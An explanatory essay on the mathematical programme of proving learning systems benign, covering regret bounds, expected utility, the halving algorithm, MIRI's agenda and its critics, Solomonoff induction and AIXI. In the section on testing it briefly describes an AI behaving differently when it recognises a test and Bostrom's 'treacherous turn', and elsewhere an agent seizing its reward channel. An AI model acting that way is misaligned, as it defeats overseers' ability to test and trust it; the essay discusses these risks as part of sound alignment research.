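# Axiomatic theory of learning systems and proofs of benign behaviour as a strategy for AI alignment

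## What would it mean to prove that a learning system is benign?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that act in the interests of the people they serve. The leading AI companies pursue it mainly by experiment. They train a system, test it and correct the problems they find. A smaller group of researchers wants a mathematical theory from which they could prove, before anyone switches a system on, that it is benign, meaning that it will not act against the interests of the people it serves. The theory would be axiomatic, which means that its claims would follow from a short list of explicit assumptions. It would apply to learning systems, whose behaviour depends on data they receive after the programmers have finished their work.

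A theorem needs a property that can be written in symbols, so every proof in this field replaces benign behaviour in that ordinary sense with something narrower, such as a cap on the number of errors or on lost reward.

### Agents, environments and regret

The usual model has an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced. In each turn, the agent observes one input and writes one output, which affects what the environment does next.

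Let a denote an action, o an observation and h the history of actions and observations so far. A policy π is a rule that maps the history to the next action, or to probabilities π(a | h) over possible actions. An environment μ gives the probabilities μ(o | h, a) of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Each step also yields a reward between 0 and 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π over T steps in environment μ.

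The agent has something to learn when μ is unknown at the start. It considers a set of possible environments, called the hypothesis class H. The problem is realizable if the true environment is in H and nonrealizable otherwise. Many learners also have a prior, which gives each hypothesis ν in H a weight w(ν) before the learner has seen any data, with the weights adding up to 1. When new data arrive, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the data and then rescaling so that the total is 1 again. For example, if two hypotheses start at ½ each and give the latest observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

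Regret measures what ignorance costs. It is the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for the true environment:

Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ)

Suppose a machine has two levers, and one pays out 70% of the time and the other 40%. Someone who knew this and had 100 pulls would use only the better lever and expect 70 payouts. A learner that spends 10 pulls on the worse lever before settling on the better one expects 67, so its regret is 3. The Bayesian regret is the average regret over all hypotheses, each weighted by its prior.

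### Expected utility as an axiomatic theory

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard example of an axiomatic theory of choice in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ⪯ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ~ B means that it is indifferent, and {pA, (1−p)C} is the lottery with probability p of A and otherwise C. There are four axioms:

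- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A.
- Transitivity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
- Continuity: if A ⪯ B ⪯ C, then some probability p makes {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- Independence: if A ⪯ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1−p)C} for every C and every p.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function u. This function assigns a number to each outcome, and a lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

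The proof assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome in between, Continuity guarantees a gamble between the best and worst that the agent likes exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and likes Bangkok exactly as much as a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok has utility ¾. Independence allows one to replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. This reduces the lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility.

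One attraction of working this way is that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a specific axiom. People do reject them. The economist Maurice Allais found a well-known case against Independence, which runs roughly as follows with a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the $2,400 that both options pay on the same 66 tickets is removed, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. Independence forbids this switch because both options changed in the same way.

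The four axioms constrain only the pattern of an agent's preferences, so an agent can satisfy them all and have any goal. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that this persuaded her the danger from AI was real. Once she saw values written as a utility function and an agent as an optimiser of it, she could find no mathematical reason why an AI would care about humans. Expected utility is therefore at most one component of a theory of benign systems, and it also leaves out learning.

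### A complete theorem about a learner

Suppose a learner faces a stream of yes-or-no questions. It has N hypotheses, each with an answer to every question, and one of them is always right, though the learner does not know which. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that have not yet been wrong. It answers each question the way most hypotheses on the list do. Then it learns the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Computer scientists call this rule the halving algorithm.

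Theorem: the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

When the learner errs, at least half of the hypotheses on the list gave the wrong answer, because the learner went with the majority (after a tie, exactly half did). The learner removes all of these from the list, so after M mistakes at most N/2ᴹ hypotheses remain. It never removes the hypothesis that is always right, so at least one remains. Hence 1 ≤ N/2ᴹ, so M ≤ log₂ N.

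With 1,024 hypotheses, the learner can make at most 10 mistakes, since ten halvings reduce 1,024 to 1. A cruder learner that follows one hypothesis until it fails and then moves to the next could make 1,023 mistakes with the same list. The proof uses no probabilities, and it holds even if an opponent picks each question to make the learner err. It also bounds regret. Since the best hypothesis makes no mistakes, the learner's regret never exceeds log₂ N if each mistake adds one unit of loss.

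Theory of this kind can also show what no learner could achieve. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that, for a given class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes any deterministic learner can guarantee equals what is now called the Littlestone dimension of the class. This is the depth of the deepest tree of questions in which each answer determines the next question, all branches are equally long, and every possible sequence of answers fits some hypothesis in the class.

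The majority-vote theorem limits the learner to ten mistakes, but it does not limit when they occur. If all 1,024 hypotheses agree on the first million questions, the learner answers every question correctly but rules out no hypotheses, so it may still make all ten mistakes later.

The theorem also counts all mistakes equally. That is reasonable for sorting photographs, but if the question is whether a chemical plant can safely open a valve, a single mistake may do irreversible harm, so a guarantee of no more than ten is inadequate. Researchers in the field use the word "trap" for a state that an agent cannot leave and that has permanently bad consequences.

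The learner can also be impractical to run. If the hypotheses are all the rules that fit into 100 bits, the learner is guaranteed to make at most 100 mistakes, but it has to compute the predictions of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses at every question, which no computer can do.

### The three parts of a proof

Even this small theorem has the three parts that any proof of benign behaviour must have: an assumption about the world (one hypothesis is always right), an exact description of a system (majority vote over the hypotheses that have not yet been wrong), and a formal property (at most log₂ N mistakes) that stands in for what people want from the system.

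Kosoy (2019) proves a more ambitious result with the same parts in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. She observes that most known regret bounds either treat the agent's life as a series of separate episodes or assume that the environment has no traps. Her theorem does neither, but it assumes that the agent can occasionally let an external advisor choose its action. The system is a variant of posterior sampling, a method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, with probability given by its current weight, and acts as if it were true. The formal property is a bound on regret. Low regret is benign only to the extent that the reward tracks what people want, which is a further assumption.

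Each part can fail even when the mathematics is correct. *Binomial Weighting*, a short note on the halving algorithm and its relatives, cautions that one cannot in general hope for a hypothesis that never errs. Without one, the list can run empty, leaving the learner with no hypothesis to follow. Physical assumptions can also fail. Soares and Fallenstein recall a search algorithm meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A proof about a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would have missed this. The formal property can be satisfied in an unintended way. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent with a very high reward score may have seized control of the channel through which the reward arrives.

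### Kinds of guarantee

Under its assumption, the majority-vote theorem rules out an eleventh mistake with certainty, but many results in learning theory are probabilistic. For example, a learner might again have 1,024 hypotheses, but with questions that come independently from one fixed source. It studies n answered examples and then adopts any hypothesis that fits them all. A hypothesis that is wrong more than 1% of the time fits all n examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that any such hypothesis does so is at most 1,024 × 0.99ⁿ. With 1,384 examples, this is below one in a thousand, so the learner's error rate is at most 1% with probability at least 99.9%. This guarantee applies only if future questions come from the same source as the examples.

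Asymptotic guarantees are weaker still, because they only describe the limit of unlimited data, time or computation. A typical one is that regret per step tends to zero as the number of steps grows, which is compatible with terrible behaviour for the first trillion steps. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* presents an algorithm with a guarantee of this type, but uses "unambitious", which includes not seeking arbitrary power, in place of "benign". In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable algorithm for learning from reward must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks this holds for today's neural networks too, but adds that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the speed of convergence. Without knowing the speed, one cannot tell how long a system could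 behave badly before its regret becomes small.

Proofs also differ in whether they are about a design or a single trained system. The majority-vote theorem is about a design, because it holds for every list of hypotheses and every run. A proof about a trained system could take one learner partway through its run, with three hypotheses left on its list, and check that all three output "no" on the question of whether to open the valve. This proof needs no theory of learning and is more specific than the general theorem, but the learner's other answers must be checked separately. The design and the trained system differ more in the case of a neural network, where the design is a training procedure and the trained system is the enormous table of numbers it produces.

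Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that understanding a system formally requires knowing precisely what problem it should solve and precisely why this practical system will solve it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but theorists can start on the first now. They compare this to chess, where Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. The tree is far too large to build, so his description did not yield a usable program, but it gave people the concepts to judge the shortcuts that real programs take.

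### A short history of the programme

That argument comes from the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit among the first to work on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI called the agenda's central problem "highly reliable agent design", meaning a complete, principled account of how an agent should reason and decide. It had four topics: agents that are part of the world they model, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts that take too much computation to work out, and reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. The agenda left out the verification of ordinary programs because an active research community was already working on it.

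Doubts about how well the plan fit actual AI soon affected it. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would spend most of their time on a second agenda, focused on machine learning. The following year Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, called highly reliable agent design a "complete axiomatic approach". He meant that its end product would be a set of axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, chosen because they or their consequences are desirable in themselves. His assessment was largely sceptical, but the label describes the approach fairly.

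Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. In the interview with Petillo, she describes it as part of the broader search for a mathematics of agents and distinguishes it from MIRI's earlier models, many of which drew on the theory of formal proof. She starts instead from learning theory and from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run, and tries to add what they lack. She defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She intends the definition to cover humans as well as machines, partly because she hopes to use the theory to formalise how an AI could learn human values. Her 2023 update organised the open problems around AIXI's shortcomings.

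MIRI has since moved to outreach and policy because, according to Kosoy, it believes too little time remains to develop the theory. She disagrees, and argues that any extra time gained through policy would be best used to work on foundations. Kosoy has since published on variants of online prediction and recorded lectures for new researchers. Government-backed alignment research also includes learning theory. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, aims to understand how training dynamics and inductive biases (a method's built-in preferences for some solutions over others) shape a system's behaviour in new situations. This work concerns the systems people actually train, whereas Kosoy's programme begins with agents in general.

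## Why look for proofs when systems can be tested?

AI companies test their systems before release, so the case for proofs starts with what tests cannot establish.

### The limits of testing

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p and every trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

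p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where regulators require it for side effects that no trial patient had. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had a stroke, the upper limit on the risk of stroke is 1 in 1,000. The true risk may be much lower, but the trial cannot show that it is zero.

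By the same rule, it takes about three million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. A system that fails once in a million uses and handles a billion requests a day will still fail about a thousand times a day.

That may be acceptable for a chatbot that gives a wrong date, but not where a failure kills people. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the usual statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for life-critical software. They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, in which separately written versions of a program run side by side so that one can cover for another's faults. Suppose engineers want to show by testing that a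 car's electronic steering runs for an average of a billion hours between failures. They would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take 10,000 cars 34 years of driving day and night.

Testers can learn more from a trial than whether the system passed. A language model answers partly at random, so any single query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably as the set gets larger, so developers can extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst queries in a large deployment. The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous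 chemical synthesis and seeking power. This weakens the argument from the rule of three. However, developers must choose in advance which behaviour to look for, and the forecasts become less reliable the more the real queries differ from the test queries.

The rule of three depends on the same match. If users send a kind of request that the testers never tried, three million clean trials are no evidence about how the system will respond. The bound also fails if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the trials then measure only its behaviour under test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it needs people's cooperation and stops once it is powerful enough to do without it. Running more trials of the same kind does not help with either problem.

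The majority-vote theorem avoids both because it holds for any sequence of questions, but it requires that one hypothesis is always right. A proof therefore replaces an assumption about the test sample with assumptions about the world or the system, which is worthwhile only if people have better reason to believe the new ones.

### Dewey's case for the research, and his doubts

Dewey considered whether to pay for the search in his 2017 assessment of highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it, found that these did not capture MIRI's views well, and fell back on a simple one:

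1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and for many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. So without such a description, the designers are likely to cause a catastrophe.

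Basic understanding might protect against problems nobody has foreseen, so the argument for seeking it does not depend on any particular failure. Dewey agreed that basic science has an outstanding record, citing Maxwell and Turing among his examples, and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted whether HRAD would provide that understanding.

He could not find any case of someone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He considered Hutter's AIXI a particularly strong example, because it is very close to HRAD and had not been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration made a much weaker case than MIRI needed.

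Dewey also doubted that HRAD's concepts would fit the first advanced systems. One might in theory describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones. But that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail. An exact theory might also require too much computation, and an approximation that needed less might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

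Dewey's other reservation was that few AI researchers supported the work. The year before, seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five HRAD papers. Some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. One reason to discount this evidence is that, as a commenter pointed out, all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Another is that Dewey believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

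Dewey's overall credence was about 20% that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible, assuming that HRAD reached a high level of maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising. With such training, a very harmful decision would have to emerge from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Allowing for this alternative, he lowered his credence that mature HRAD would be very helpful to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to funding.

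Both figures assume that the theory matures, so to get the probability that HRAD will succeed, one would have to multiply by the chance that it matures in time. Even so, Dewey wanted to support some of the work, partly because few other funders would.

### Soares's reply and an example from software

Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, called the four-step argument a decent summary but changed the third step. He thought developers could make many seemingly small mistakes early in a design that would make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared these to a choice made by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that misses the marker can run on into neighbouring memory, and decades later the choice is still a major source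 of security flaws.

Soares did not think the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) had to be free of bugs, or literally proven safe, to be worth running. He thought even a serious flaw would usually produce a system that did not work. If a careful team failed, he expected that it either could not make the system capable enough, or could easily see that the system was misaligned but could not correct this in a reasonable time. In the second case, the team's tests have worked, but the team does not understand what to change.

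He agreed with Dewey that AIXI had had limited influence. He thought this was because it combines ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as penalties for complicated hypotheses. He offered Bayes, Turing and Shannon as better examples of basic theory, since their work helps engineers choose the right tools and judge whether they are making progress. Their work is useful theory, but it does not quite answer Dewey, who had asked for a case where someone had used a complete description of a system to improve it.

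The researcher Kaj Sotala suggested a precedent from ordinary software, where several processes often have to share the same data. Programmers easily make errors here. For example, process 1 may lock file A and wait for file B while process 2 has locked B and is waiting for A, so that both wait forever. To reason about such cases, computer scientists developed temporal logics, in which one can write requirements such as

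□(request → ◇access)

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some later moment", so the formula requires that every process that asks for access eventually gets it. Programmers can use such formulas to guide the design and check the finished program. The formulas do not cover the user interface or the amount of memory the program needs. Sotala thought HRAD might similarly produce formal requirements for part of an AI's design, without completely describing the AI.

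His example also shows how much depends on the choice of requirement. A process that waits a thousand years for its file satisfies the formula, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Asymptotic guarantees for learning systems have the same weakness.

### Bridges, rockets and the role of theory

Kosoy and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued online about whether theory is what makes engineering safe. Shah objected to theoretical guarantees of safety, not to theory in general. He thought that in a complicated environment one either proves nothing or proves something from unrealistic assumptions. He imagined a designer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed a certain value and proves that the bridge will stand, but it collapses from resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into large swings.

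Kosoy answered that a valid proof for all forces below K would already cover resonance, whether or not the designer had heard of it. Resonance follows from the equation of motion for a simple oscillator, a mass m held by a spring:

m x″ + c x′ + k x = F(t)

Here x is the displacement, k the stiffness, c the friction and F(t) the outside force. A steady force K moves the mass by K/k. A force that never exceeds K but alternates at the system's natural frequency moves it by up to K/(2ζk), where ζ is a measure of friction called the damping ratio. With ζ = 0.01, that is 50 times as far. A designer who tried to prove that the bridge could withstand every force below K would therefore fail. The flawed proof in Shah's story must contain a further assumption, such as that the load is steady. Kosoy concluded that a theorist only has to find a reasonable set of assumptions, not list every way a system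 can fail.

Shah replied that he meant a designer who had never seen resonance bring down a bridge and so would not think to include it in the model. The proof would then give false confidence. He added that theory is most central in sciences like physics, where it describes observations and needs no assumptions about a complicated environment.

Kosoy is right about the mathematics, but her reply relies on an equation of motion that physicists had already found and tested. Nobody has an equivalent for AI systems that learn, and her research programme aims to find one. Until it succeeds, an AI designer is closer to Shah's bridge builder than to a modern engineer.

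Some failures, such as those of rockets, are too expensive to learn from. Kosoy thought that confidence in safety comes from both theory and tests, and that projects should rely more on theory when they are more novel or the stakes are higher. Engineers who send a spaceship to Mars test its modules on Earth, but they need theory to predict from those tests how the modules will behave on Mars. Shah agreed that engineers have to extrapolate, but denied that they need theorems to do it. He said he seldom proves his own code correct, yet extrapolates well enough to new programming problems. Kosoy said that she often relies on algorithms because someone has proved that they work, for example to solve systems of linear equations. When the assumptions behind such a proof are only roughly true, one can sometimes calculate how much the error matters.

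They also disagreed about which assumptions a mathematician can express. Shah would like to assume, for instance, that a human thinking for a day is safe, but he doubted that this could be expressed in terms of neural networks. Kosoy sketched a possible way to do so. Suppose a theorem showed that a certain network can learn any function in a class F to a given accuracy. If the human's day of thought is a function in F, and is safe in some formal sense, then a network trained to imitate it is safe too. Shah expected to find one of these linking assumptions implausible.

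Research could settle part of the disagreement. Kosoy hoped for a theorem that standard training efficiently learns every function satisfying some simple, natural condition. Shah guessed that any such theorem would either require data that grows exponentially with the size of the input or depend on a condition that most real tasks violate. Kosoy thought this was a good point to disagree on because Shah's guess is falsifiable. She argued that simple learning algorithms already work on images, speech, games and protein folding with few changes, so the assumptions about the world that they rely on cannot be very complicated.

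Shah used a coin-tossing game to illustrate another reason to prefer an imperfect method. A fair coin is tossed 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each toss with probability 1%. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. With A, you answer correctly about 97% of the time, since a few misreports matter only when the tosses are nearly balanced. With B, you answer correctly 75% of the time, because you are always right if you finish it and right half the time if you have to guess. Shah did not offer this as a realistic model of alignment, and the result depends on A's errors being independent and rarely decisive. If any misreport lost the game, A would succeed only 81% of the time, and with 100 tosses only 37%.

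Kosoy agreed that under time pressure it might be better to combine unrealistic models with data and informal reasoning. But she saw no reason to give up on realistic models so early, and she expected the attempt to yield useful insights even if it failed.

### The range of ambitions

Some of these disputes arise because people who defend theoretical work want different things from it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments for HRAD:

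| Argument | What the theory has to provide | Who makes it | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding relevant to safety, with no claim that this work matters most | Wei Dai, about decision theory | The work may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, exact or not | Several MIRI researchers, including Soares | Inexact concepts may be too remote from real systems to help |
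| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand | Abram Demski of MIRI thinks it possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any given agent will act | John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher | An exact theory may not exist, or may not help |

Dai took the objection in the first row seriously enough to give it as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

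The last two arguments differ in which systems a theory must cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people satisfactorily understand and predict how some advanced AI system will act, and the designers can choose a system that suits the theory. Prediction requires a theory that does this for every AI system, including a neural network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the argument from prediction, although some critics, including Dewey, seem to attribute it to MIRI.

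The paper grew out of *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, a forum post by Rice, writing as riceissa (2020). In a comment on the post, Kosoy called predicting arbitrary agents too ambitious. She cited Rice's theorem, a 1950s result by a different Rice, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem does not rule out proofs about programs of a restricted design, so Kosoy wants constraints on how the agent is built. Wentworth compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict a gas without following each molecule. The theorem is only a limited objection to such a theory, because approximate predictions do not require a procedure that is right about every possible program.

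Kosoy preferred to rank goals by the strength of the guarantee they would provide. Her Plan A is a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm and a proof that the algorithm is aligned. If there were no proof, she would accept a solid base of theory and evidence like the one behind modern cryptography.

In Plan B, the proof is about a different algorithm that is too slow to use, and informal arguments and experiments suggest that the practical one is equally aligned. Kosoy compares this to Q-learning, a method for learning how valuable each action is in each situation. The original method provably converges on the right values but is impractical for large problems. Engineers designed deep Q-learning by analogy, using a neural network to estimate the values. It works in practice, although Kosoy knew of no convergence proof for it.

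Plan C drops the proof of alignment. It requires rigorous models of every possible way to fail, together with informal arguments that the chosen algorithm avoids them. Kosoy thought a sane civilisation would not build AGI until Plan A was ready. In the actual world, she would use the best plan available once competing projects became too dangerous to ignore.

Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about HRAD because they concern the AI system that people will eventually build. HRAD would have to improve the understanding of reasoning, then use that understanding to help with machine learning, and then use the result to make AGI safer. He doubted that MIRI's theories would be precise enough to remain useful after so many steps. David Manheim, Rice's co-author, commented that the ability to measure the loss of precision at each step is what matters. Physicists can calculate how much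 accuracy they give up when they use Newton's laws in place of quantum theory. In economics, he argued, the model of rational agents is known to be wrong, but economists can at least begin to quantify by how much. He considered the more realistic models of behavioural economics less useful to build on because economists cannot do this for them.

Some theorists do not aim for a guarantee. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he is not trying to produce a provably safe AGI. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave. For example, he would like to define optimisation, the process by which a system steers the world into a small set of states, and to measure how much of it a given system does. He would also like to prove that anything that optimises successfully across many different worlds must contain something like a model of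 the world it is in. Such a theorem would not make any system safe, but it might help evaluators know what to look for.

Altair considers theory unusually important in AI because people may get only one chance to build an aligned system. One critic of theorem-proving accepted that premise but concluded that anyone who expects a single attempt should work on getting more. The value of theory therefore depends partly on how AI develops. If progress is gradual and early failures are survivable, developers can learn from them, as Dewey hoped, but if the first serious failure is irreversible, they need another source of confidence. Altair thinks an additional person would do more good by helping to slow AI down, but he works on theory because he is better at it.

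*How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by researchers in the same field, is similarly modest. The researchers expect mostly qualitative results, rather than numbers that engineers can use directly, such as those Newton's mechanics gives for the paths of projectiles. Knowing that an algorithm's running time grows with the cube of its input size, for example, is enough to make a programmer look for a faster one. The researchers hope to find a training method that has a probability above zero of producing corrigible agents, which accept correction. That probability could be as low as one in a trillion, so they would need further assumptions to establish a useful lower bound before they could make strong recommendations about how to write the training code.

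## What has been proved about idealised agents?

The most developed theorems are about learners and agents that nobody could build, because they would need unlimited computing power. These theorems start from a result about prediction that extends the majority-vote theorem to almost any pattern.

### Solomonoff induction

The majority-vote learner needs a finite list of hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction, described a predictor whose list contains every computer program. Choose a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits. A program p that is L bits long gets the weight

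w(p) = 2⁻ᴸ

The weight of a program p is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simpler explanations get more weight. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits so far. It then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0.

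Suppose that the sequence comes from a source μ, which may be random, and that some program can generate sequences with the same probabilities as μ. The length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, written K(μ). At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of each possible next bit, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of these squares is finite, even over an infinite sequence:

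total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K(μ)

The bound above has a short proof. It applies to a predictor that gives each source μ a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ), which is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weighting programs by length. The predictor's probabilities are a weighted average that includes μ's, so the probability it gives to any data is at least μ's probability times μ's weight. The logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the predictor's measures the predictor's total loss in bits, and is therefore at most K(μ). By a standard inequality, the expected squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the expected loss at that step, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

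If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 693. A prediction that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.02, so the expected number of predictions that far off is at most about 35,000 in an infinite sequence. The bound has the same form as the majority-vote theorem, where each of N hypotheses has a weight of 1/N and the limit is log₂ N. Neither result restricts when the errors occur.

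The main assumption, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers very weak, is that some program can generate the source. The choice of universal computer U matters little here, because switching to another changes K(μ) by at most a constant.

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because finding all the programs that fit the data would require solving the halting problem, which means telling whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Li and Teng (2026) examine in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much of the bound still holds for a predictor that only approximates the method. They measure the quality of the approximation by η, the extra loss in bits averaged over all environments according to their weights. The squared error, averaged in the same way, grows only in proportion to η, but in a single environment the extra error can be on the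 order of η · 2^K(μ).

To see why, suppose an environment always produces one fixed sequence, and the ideal predictor gives the opening of this sequence a probability of one in a million. After that opening, an approximate predictor could guess 50–50 for the next 10,000 steps. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, and only in the one case in a million where the opening occurs, so η is at most 0.01. Yet in that environment the predictor is useless for 10,000 steps. Li and Teng think this helps explain how a model can do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare settings. An excellent average score therefore guarantees little about safety in an unusual environment.

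### AIXI

Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent, AIXI, in 2000. Each observation and the reward r that comes with it together form a percept e. The programs now represent environments, so they read the agent's actions and print percepts. The mixture ξ gives the weight of all environments that would respond to given actions with given percepts:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = the sum of w(p) over all programs p that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ

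At step t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax<sub>aₜ</sub> Σ<sub>eₜ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>eₘ</sub> (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ξ includes the percepts the agent has already received, so programs that would have printed anything else drop out. This is how AIXI learns.
- rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until m, the last step of the agent's life.
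- Each Σ adds up the possible percepts, weighted by ξ, because the agent does not know which one will come.
- Each max stands for a later choice, in which the agent will pick the best action in light of what it has seen by then.
- argmax selects the action that starts the best of these plans.

With one step left, the formula reduces to picking the action with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes, but it does not in general learn what would have followed from other actions.

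The prior matters far more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct a bad prior, but an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this to prove that a suitable choice of the universal Turing machine U makes AIXI follow almost any policy.

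Take any computable policy π and a small number ε, and scale total reward so that the best possible future is worth 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever once the agent departs from it. This environment is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so there is a universal computer whose mixture favours it heavily:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

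The relative weights of ν and ξ are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). These weights stay the same while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then make the same predictions. Departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected value of doing so is more than ε.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI would stay with a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect dogmatic. In a game that pays for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The theorem also applies to harmless policies, but a designer who could write down a good enough harmless policy would not need AIXI.

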